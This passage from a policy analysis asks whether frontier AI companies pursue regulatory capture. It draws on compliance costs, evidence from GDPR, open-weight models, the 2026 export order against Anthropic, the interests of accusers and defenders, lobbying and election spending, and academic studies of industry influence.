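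The plan OpenAI proposed in June is harder to judge. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that the proposal specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. Nobody can say whether such a law would exclude small developers until those details are settled. If Congress passed the preemption first, state laws would be overridden in the meantime.

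### What compliance might cost

The best-known official estimate of compliance costs covers uses of AI, not frontier models. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues listed the tasks that the proposed AI Act would create and priced the staff time. They put the cost of setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI at €193,000 to €330,000. That is a serious expense for a small software company but very little compared with a $14 million training run. The figure is little help in estimating the cost of testing a model for its ability to design weapons.

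A rough estimate from salaries suggests that a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay to comply with a disclosure law. Suppose a developer employs ten people to write and maintain its safety framework and pays each $400,000 a year, the salary that Dave Karpf saw Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs. The $4 million total is 0.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 3% of the cost of one such training run.

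Requiring outside evaluation could put smaller developers at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's current sales but 40% of the revenue of a developer at the threshold. No proposal requires spending on this scale, and a smaller company would have fewer models and staff to examine. But if regulators came to treat Anthropic's arrangement as the standard, the requirement would raise rivals' costs much as Salop and Scheffman described. A law could prevent this by tying the amount of evaluation to the model's capability, or by paying for evaluation from a common fund that companies support in proportion to their revenue.

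### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Critics often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, as proof that regulation strengthens big technology companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested this in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, before and after the law took effect. A week afterwards, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share.

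By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, though it persisted among advertising suppliers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

The GDPR covers far more organisations than the AI safety laws do, which is an important weakness in the comparison. It applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including a one-person app business, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on a handful of companies. Small developers fall below the $500 million threshold, so the cost of meeting those duties cannot drive them out.

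But the websites in the first study were customers of the suppliers they dropped, and they may have kept the well-known ones because these seemed legally safer. AI customers could do the same. Baker Botts advises companies that buy AI tools to ask their suppliers about safety testing and incident reporting, because Anthropic's draft bill is likely to shape future contracts. If large customers demand the documents that the law requires only from large developers, a small developer will have to produce them or lose the sale. Exempting small developers from the law would not prevent that, though simpler standard documents for small companies would help.

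### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer has no control over copies of its model, so it cannot meet some duties that are merely expensive for a closed-model company.

The disclosure laws mostly do not shut out open models. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights", so publishing the weights does not break this rule. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and the law does not require them to monitor every copy of a model. An open-weight developer can write a framework, test the model before release and publish the results as easily as any other developer.

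SB 1047 was a more difficult case. Meta's complaint that nobody can shut down downloaded copies was a fair criticism of the early text, but the later version required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. The harder problem was that the original developer could still have had to answer for versions adapted by other people, because anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting a model had no duties under the bill. A court would have considered whether the person who caused harm could have caused the same harm without the model, which would have protected developers of weaker models more than those at the frontier.

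The EU's AI Act exempts open models from most documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy. The exemption ends when a model reaches the tier with the heaviest duties. The FRONTIER Act would regulate models at release, so a developer that had sold access to a model might have to assess the catastrophic risks again and issue a new report if it then wanted to publish the weights. That seems reasonable, because publishing the weights changes what other people can do with the model.

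Anthropic's framework would be the hardest for open developers to comply with. In extreme cases an agency could order a company to restrict access to a model already in use, and Amodei wrote in June that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed". Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model. An evaluator would also consider a model's active safeguards when judging its risk. A closed model might pass because its owner filters requests and bans suspicious users, while an equally capable open model might fail because anyone could remove such protections. Above some level of capability, the framework would in effect prohibit open release, whatever the developer's size.

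This would benefit Anthropic, which competes with cheaper open-weight models. Whether it would also be regulatory capture depends on how dangerous the model is. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, there is good reason to treat it differently, because it can't be withdrawn once released. If evaluators set the limit too low, the rule would remove cheap competition without making anyone safer. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring evaluators to assess how much more harm an open model would enable than existing ones already do. SB 53 similarly excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere.

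### The export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the access period was up to 30 days and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, test their models. The center already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

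On 12 June the government used a different power, an export restriction, to bar people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for all customers, and none got them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model after a request from the government. According to Lawfare's analysis, these measures together amount to a licensing system in practice.

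Anthropic, the company most associated with safety regulation and the one whose best products the government took off the market, had asked for mandatory testing that same month. It already had poor relations with the administration. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Reuters. A company that campaigns for licensing may find that its opponents decide who gets a licence. The episode does not prove that Anthropic's campaign was sincere, because companies can misjudge their own interests, but it makes licensing look much riskier for the companies that seek it than the theory of capture by strict rules usually assumes.

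Anthropic's draft bill would make a repeat less likely. Commerce would have to go to a judge before blocking a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The June framework also called for equal treatment of models with equal capabilities and a fast route to appeal. These limits would protect newcomers as well as Anthropic, and newcomers probably need them more. Anthropic had older models to sell during those 19 days and its revenue kept growing, but a start-up with one model might have lost most of its income.

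Anthropic could disable Mythos and Fable in response to the directive because it ran them on computers it controlled, whereas copies of an open-weight model would have stayed in use around the world. Customers who worry about sudden government orders therefore have a reason to prefer open models, unless the government intervenes before a model is published.

The voluntary scheme may be worse for newcomers than a published licensing law. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the scheme in early November. Established companies can ask the officials they already work with what they expect, but a new company has no published rules to consult, so it cannot tell investors how long approval will take or whether it needs approval at all.

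## Who makes the accusation, and what do they stand to gain?

Most of the prominent people who accuse AI companies of seeking strict rules have money in start-ups, open models or chips, all of which strict rules could hurt. Critics with less money at stake tend to accuse the companies of wanting weak rules. An accuser's interest is a good reason to give the accusation less weight, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

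### The accusations of 2023

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the accusation in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and said the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist known for his work at Benchmark, used Stigler's theory in a talk that September to argue that regulation favours incumbents. Both men had made their fortunes by backing new companies, and a licensing system would have made that business harder.

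Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and once taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the people attempting regulatory capture. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the danger, and that this did not fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy.

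Hinton's reply shows that people with no company to protect also feared extinction. The companies could still have been exploiting that fear, just as the bootleggers in Yandle's account profited from Sunday alcohol bans that Baptists sincerely supported.

Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, which benefit from free models, but in 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter item published by his education company, reports on lobbying by Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, so he has not aimed only at the closed-model companies. LeCun's employer gave its models away and would have suffered from rules against doing so. He also had a scientific reason for his view, having long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

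### Sacks against Anthropic

The argument resurfaced in October 2025 over *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark (2025) wrote that signs of situational awareness in AI systems were "inherently very scary" because they pointed to something complex inside them that nobody could fully explain or predict. He added that his argument did not depend on whether the systems were conscious.

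David Sacks responded with his accusation of fear-mongering and blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered on 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, by stressing how much he agreed with Vice President Vance. According to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, he also said that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of start-ups, that harming them would make no sense for the company, and that it preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws.

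This is a good answer for start-ups that buy Claude, but it doesn't cover those that build competing models or use free ones. Sacks raised their case in July 2026, when Anthropic and others were complaining that Chinese developers had copied American models. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that calling Chinese open models stolen goods would scare American companies away from all of them. His examples were Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American start-ups that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Sacks has a point, because some companies that gave up free models would probably buy from Anthropic instead. But Anthropic would gain from the complaint whether or not it was true, so its gain isn't evidence that the copying didn't happen.

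Sacks repeated the accusation in August, while Amodei was arguing with the investor Gavin Baker, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei complained of a Silicon Valley "shorthand" that equates all regulation with capture, and said many people outside the industry see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Sacks replied that regulation often exists because rich industry groups persuaded governments to write the rules they wanted, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Both generalisations are sometimes true, but neither man supported his with the text of a particular rule.

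Baker's own complaint does not fit well with the theory that Anthropic spreads fear of AI to gain an advantage. He said that Amodei's warnings had added to public opposition to data centres and were making business difficult for AI companies. If he is right, the warnings are also expensive for Anthropic, which has promised to pay for about $900 billion of computing, much of it in data centres that suppliers have yet to build.

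Sacks had private interests as well as a public office. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by a group that campaigns against the industry's influence, reports that he had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But filings showed that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. In December 2025 President Trump assigned him to organise a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Many of those AI-related companies probably only use AI and would have no obligations under SB 53, so the number of investments overstates how much Sacks stood to gain from defeating similar laws.

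Anthropic's defenders had interests too. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) described the support of Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has more direct reasons to resist. On stage at a conference, Huang took a phone call from President Trump, agreed that there had been too much alarm about AI, and said companies could choose their own pace, according to an Associated Press report in The Tribune. A slower industry would buy fewer chips. Anthropic also lobbies for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and export controls had already cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales by the end of 2025. Huang and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have both embraced open-weight models, which Olson notes some businesses use to protect themselves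 from the frontier companies. But Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it would share in any profits that regulation brought Anthropic.

### What an interest does to an accusation

Someone who would make an accusation whether or not it was true gives a listener little information by making it. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that a company is attempting capture and that it isn't. Suppose also that an investor who dislikes regulation would accuse the company 90% of the time if it were guilty and 80% of the time if it were innocent. After hearing the accusation, the listener should put the probability of guilt at:

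0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

In an invented example, a disinterested observer might make the accusation 60% of the time if the company were guilty and 10% if it were innocent. Hearing it from that person should raise the probability of guilt from 50% to about 86%. An interested accuser's word should barely change anyone's mind, because they would probably make the accusation either way. Amodei's denials should also count for little, since a guilty company would deny the accusation too.

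Readers can check an argument's steps no matter who makes it. Andreessen's claim that licences protect established firms depends on how licensing works, and Stigler's figures on airlines and road carriers support it. Similarly, the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 counts against the claim that the law burdens start-ups, even though Anthropic benefits from pointing it out. An accuser's interest is still a reason to look for what they left out. Sacks, for example, stressed the cost of state laws to start-ups but said little about the harm those laws might prevent.

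Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, has no obvious stake in the dispute and also thinks the leading companies are building a "moat". But the moat he described to the Associated Press doesn't depend on a law. A company that looks like the safest choice attracts investors, chipmakers and suppliers of computing power, leaving smaller competitors with less money and computing power. This would be clever marketing, but it would be regulatory capture only if it changed policy.

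### Critics who worry about present harms

Several critics argue that talk of extinction benefits the companies by distracting from the damage AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the 2023 pause letter by saying it ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, published the most detailed recent version of the accusation, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It begins with the cigarette companies, which fought regulation from 1953 by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new method, warning of a future catastrophe so large that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information seem minor. Official American and European documents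 from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

The order of events is suggestive, but the companies' lobbying papers on the AI Act dealt with risk classes, copyright and independent experts, and France and Germany had their own start-ups to protect. None of these concerns depended on a fear of human extinction. Kayser-Bril also treats Musk's signature on the pause letter as part of an industry strategy, though OpenAI, the market leader, did not adopt the proposal.

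Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar argument in September 2026. She told the Associated Press that the new debate about existential risk had pushed aside present dangers, and pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. The AP also mentioned surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres as subjects the companies would find less comfortable. Shoker's experience inside the industry makes her a more useful witness than most, but she described the debate's effect and did not show that anyone had planned it.

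Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the theory in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. American voters also seem able to worry about both, since 43 cities voted in November 2026 to restrict data centres, less than two months after Amodei's essay on pacing.

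But legislators don't have time to address everything that worries voters. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the laws the companies found easiest to accept, deal mainly with catastrophic risk and do almost nothing about surveillance or working conditions. A company might well prefer legislators to spend their time on such laws.

Critics who focus on AI's present harms rarely stand to make money from the outcome, but they compete with safety groups for grants and public attention. This gives them a modest interest in describing extinction risk as a distraction.

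### Advocates of a pause

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also compares AI companies with tobacco companies but draws the opposite conclusion. In May 2024 he told The Guardian that the industry had distracted the world from the risk of extinction, much as tobacco companies had delayed rules on smoking for decades. He thought lobbying had widened the discussion from extinction to every kind of AI risk, which weakened the case for strict, urgent rules.

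Meta and IBM's campaign against strict safety rules that year and the opposition to SB 1047 both support Tegmark's view, but Amodei's years of warnings about catastrophe do not. Kayser-Bril and Tegmark could both be partly right, about different companies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and advised Jacob Coxon before his resignation, believes even open warnings can weaken regulation. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk in September 2026 was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. His criticism fits the White House Accord better than it fits Amodei's later demands for a law.

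Kokotajlo and Tegmark lead organisations that campaign for much stricter limits than any company has accepted, so they will tend to see a smaller concession as a trick, whatever the company's reasons.

### Who spends the most on lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI spend far less on federal lobbying than the older technology companies, according to the reports that companies must file. The table combines Issue One's figures, first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight and later reports.

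| Federal lobbying, in millions of dollars | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 9.4 | Less than 5.9 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 5.6 | Less than 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Meta spent more than eight times as much as Anthropic on lobbying in 2025. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that the ratio had fallen to less than three by the third quarter of 2026, though Meta still spent the most of any Big Tech company. Nvidia's figures are not strictly comparable with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code, while the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026)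 describes this difference and puts Nvidia's 2025 total at $6 million.

The totals cover everything a company lobbies about. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) describes Meta trying to add legal immunity to a bill on children's online safety, an effort that has little to do with extinction risk. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 focused on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

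OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying filing lists antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. This complicates OpenAI's statements in September that it didn't need a waiver to hold safety talks. But filings list the subjects lobbyists raised and often don't show what they asked for, so OpenAI may have wanted something much narrower than permission for companies to slow AI development together.

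Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the companies were lobbying as much for government support as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, claimed in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it may be, but Anthropic's lobbying and the 2026 election spending show that not all of it is.

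### Money in the 2026 elections

Andreessen and his firm accuse others of regulatory capture, and they also paid for much of the largest campaign to limit AI regulation. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they and their partners supplied about $100 million for Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Andreessen's firm also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which gives it another reason to want light rules.

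The network wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws, one of its strategists told Fox News (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). It copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of rewarding friendly candidates in both parties and punishing hostile ones, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Meta set up separate committees for state elections and had put about $65 million into them by early 2026 to elect state politicians who would regulate AI lightly.

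On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has ties to super PACs of its own. Many news outlets assumed the first gift would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had prohibited this and neither organisation had corrected the reports. Anthropic (2026) later confirmed that the restriction covered both gifts.

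The restriction matters less than it appears to. Such a non-profit may not make election campaigning its main activity, so it usually has to keep campaigning below half of its spending. If Anthropic's money pays for public education, it raises the group's total spending, which lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Many of those donors are anonymous, so voters cannot tell what interests they have.

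Anthropic and its staff also gave money that could go towards elections:

- Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).
- Several employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.
- By the end of March, employees had given more than $880,000 directly to campaigns, against about $300,000 from OpenAI's employees, as Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* calculated.
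- Days before the November vote, the company gave $900,000 to Democratic Party committees and voter-turnout efforts in California, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026).

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the congressional results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

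| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million opposing him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone does not explain the result. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

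Leading the Future also lost some support over the Bores race. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. He later signed OpenAI's November essay on limiting superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier gift. OpenAI has said it is independent of the network, but a donation of that size from its president is at least as good evidence of the rules its leaders wanted as the essay is.

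Some politicians took the money without adopting the network's views. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then publicly backed state AI rules. But the network doesn't need to persuade every politician, because a federal law has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president. Its spokesman noted that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants no new law can succeed with far fewer allies than a group that wants one, so regulatory capture is easier to buy when the aim is weak rules.

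### Who pays for the safety groups

The safety groups deserve the same scrutiny as the investors. In his Townhall column, Erick Erickson argued that Anthropic's owners also fund the movement that demands regulation of Anthropic. He noted that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's resignation post belonged to people who run groups that have received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. Erickson put Moskovitz's total spending on AI safety advocacy at more than $1 billion.

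Erickson disclosed that Claude had written nearly all of the column, and it contains mistakes. Tallinn, not Moskovitz, led Anthropic's first large funding round. The column also presents the Sanders bill as a response to Coxon's post, though Sanders had announced it five days earlier. But Tallinn and Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic and do fund safety work, so the connection needs an explanation.

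The simplest explanation is that both men worried about AI before Anthropic existed, and then invested in a company that claimed to share their worry. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and signed its pause letter. Paying for a campaign to stop AI development would be an unlikely way to raise the value of Anthropic shares, because a long pause would disrupt the company's plans for growth. Funding groups that favour compulsory evaluators and export controls would make more commercial sense, because Anthropic has asked for both. An investor's donations to those groups therefore deserve more suspicion than donations to groups that want a ban.

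The groups also have interests separate from their donors'. An organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose its purpose, and probably its income, if people stopped expecting one. Olson reports that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. The groups' predictions, like Andreessen's accusations, therefore deserve less weight when they rest only on the speaker's word than when the speaker gives reasons that others can check.

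Evaluators would also gain paying customers from a law that made outside testing compulsory. But Conrad Stosz, who works for the evaluation lab Transluce and chairs a forum of evaluators, criticised the way companies were arranging tests. He told the Associated Press in September that they were choosing their own evaluators and setting their own terms, when they could have asked for more oversight from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stosz used to lead that center, so he may be partial to it, but the arrangement he criticised could bring his current employer work. Amodei's November plan, which gave government agencies a role in testing, partly addressed his criticism.

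## What have studies of industry influence on AI policy found?

Researchers have mostly found AI companies pushing for weak or voluntary rules, with little sign of them using safety arguments to get strict ones. But nobody set out to count requests for strict rules, and most of the evidence predates the companies' strongest demands for regulation in 2026.

### What policy experts see

Much lobbying happens in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who see some of it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes about what capture of US AI policy might look like and how companies were trying to influence policy. One interviewee worked in Congress and another used to. Five were academics or researchers, and the other ten interviews were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working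 for a company that builds general-purpose models.

Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for instance by warning of an arms race with China or offering a company's own safety policy as a model for the law. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

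Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. A think tank executive said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, so they weren't trying to protect themselves through regulation. An economist said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

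Most interviewees did not think that US policy was already captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. They also disagreed about what regulation was for, suggesting 14 different goals. Only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. People who disagree this much about the public interest will also disagree about whether a policy goes against it.

The interviews show what a small group of well-placed people had noticed, but not how well any of the tactics worked. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies support regulation in public and are much less supportive in private. They base this partly on TIME's report on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so the finding is not fully independent of that report.

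Several of the experts' judgements from early 2024 are now dated. Developers now have a business worth protecting, as Anthropic's revenue shows. The economist's point about training costs is less dated. Only four interviewees thought donations were an important channel of influence, but a fifth interviewee expected them to become one, and they did in the 2026 elections.

The US government has changed direction more than once since the interviews. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and the commerce secretary said that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the government was turning to the same body to review new models. Experts interviewed today might still worry most about weak rules, but probably more than three of them would mention competition.

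### Arguments in the news

Abeba Birhane and colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab studied press reports. They listed 27 patterns of capture, ranging from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws and sponsoring research. Two people then read each of 100 news articles and marked every pattern they saw. The final count was 249 instances.

Of the 100 articles the AI Accountability Lab studied, 75 were Reuters articles that appeared around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a private forum where the researchers had been sharing articles about regulation and capture. The two groups gave quite different results. The lab's own summary wrongly says that all 100 articles appeared around the four events.

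| | 75 Reuters articles | 25 articles from the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture patterns | 170 | 79 |
| Instances per article | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Articles showing lobbying | 3% | 40% |
| Articles showing a "revolving door" between government and industry | 5% | 24% |

The Reuters articles are the better evidence, because the researchers chose them by a systematic search. A sample taken around summits and negotiations can show which arguments companies and officials use when governments are making decisions, but not how common those arguments are the rest of the time. It also makes trends hard to interpret. Articles from around the French summit in early 2025 contained about three patterns each, up from about two in the earlier periods. Influence may have grown, or the increase may reflect the summit itself, where Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the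 AI industry.

The periods studied also left out two episodes that matter for David T's accusation. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, five months before the first period began, and the last months of the fight over SB 1047 fell between the second and third. But the British summit was largely about catastrophic risk, so safety arguments for strict rules had a fair chance of appearing in at least one period.

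The researchers found arguments that seemed to justify regulatory capture in 49 of the 100 articles. Safety arguments were not among the 11 that recurred. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. Nearly all the arguments favoured fewer, later or voluntary rules. That may partly reflect what the researchers were looking for, since they describe captured regulators as too lenient.

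The labels involved a lot of judgement. The two readers, working separately, marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Some of the patterns are also very different from capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. For example, a company that breaks copyright law has not changed any policy. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

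News coverage is a particularly poor guide to lobbying. Experts called advocacy important in 13 of the 17 interviews, but only about two of the 75 Reuters articles showed any lobbying. Reporters can quote a speech at a summit much more easily than a conversation in a senator's office.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped witnesses' statements into themes, concentrating on ideas that rested on familiar visions of technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest. This method can identify assumptions shared by witnesses from industry, universities and government, but not whether those assumptions changed a bill. Concentrating on the industry's ideas probably also made Leach more likely to find them.

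### The race with China as a lobbying argument

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri examines the appeal to national interest in detail. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. This belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules slow innovation, and that being ahead makes a country safer even if its technology is riskier. Abiri argues that all three are false. His case against the second is the least certain, because most research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules.

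The best evidence about the companies is their March 2025 advice on the White House's AI Action Plan. OpenAI argued that state laws might weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also used the rivalry with China to argue for more government oversight, asking that federal agencies be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

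These documents show what the companies thought would persuade this government. The president had already said that the plan should "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so anyone responding had good reason to write about dominance. Abiri also chose the quotations to illustrate an argument and did not count how often companies made that argument.

The argument is older than the current debate about AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. China's government has also loosened rules, which some scholars attribute to the race. Its July 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a plan to license every service in advance, though they kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

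### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge's main claim is that safety arguments can also serve companies that want weak rules. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about how file-sharing networks dealt with copyright law. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law, or it can try to change what the law will be. Yew and Judge put three AI safety practices in the second group: evaluations, alignment techniques and the release of open models.

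Evaluations are the clearest case. Companies promise to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They describe the tests as rigorous, which makes the promise sound dependable. But they also say that the science of testing is too "nascent" for lawmakers to write detailed rules yet. OpenAI made this point to the US government in 2023, and Amodei made it about SB 1047 in 2024. More research then makes the tests look more credible and the voluntary promises more like an adequate substitute for law.

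The two statements can both be true, because the best available test may still not be good enough to write into law. Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may protect people, and they don't claim that the companies adopted them in bad faith. Their evidence is a set of examples. They didn't count how often companies argued this way or test whether lawmakers were persuaded.

Later events support part of the argument. SB 53 adopted a voluntary practice, publishing a safety framework, but made it a legal duty. Yew and Judge had expected voluntary practices to prevent binding rules. In June 2026 Amodei also stopped asking lawmakers to wait.

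AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a similar complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and AI Now sees the agreements as a sign that the government had let industry expertise lead. It contrasts them with how hard large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 that year. The contrast fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which came to view the amended bill more favourably.

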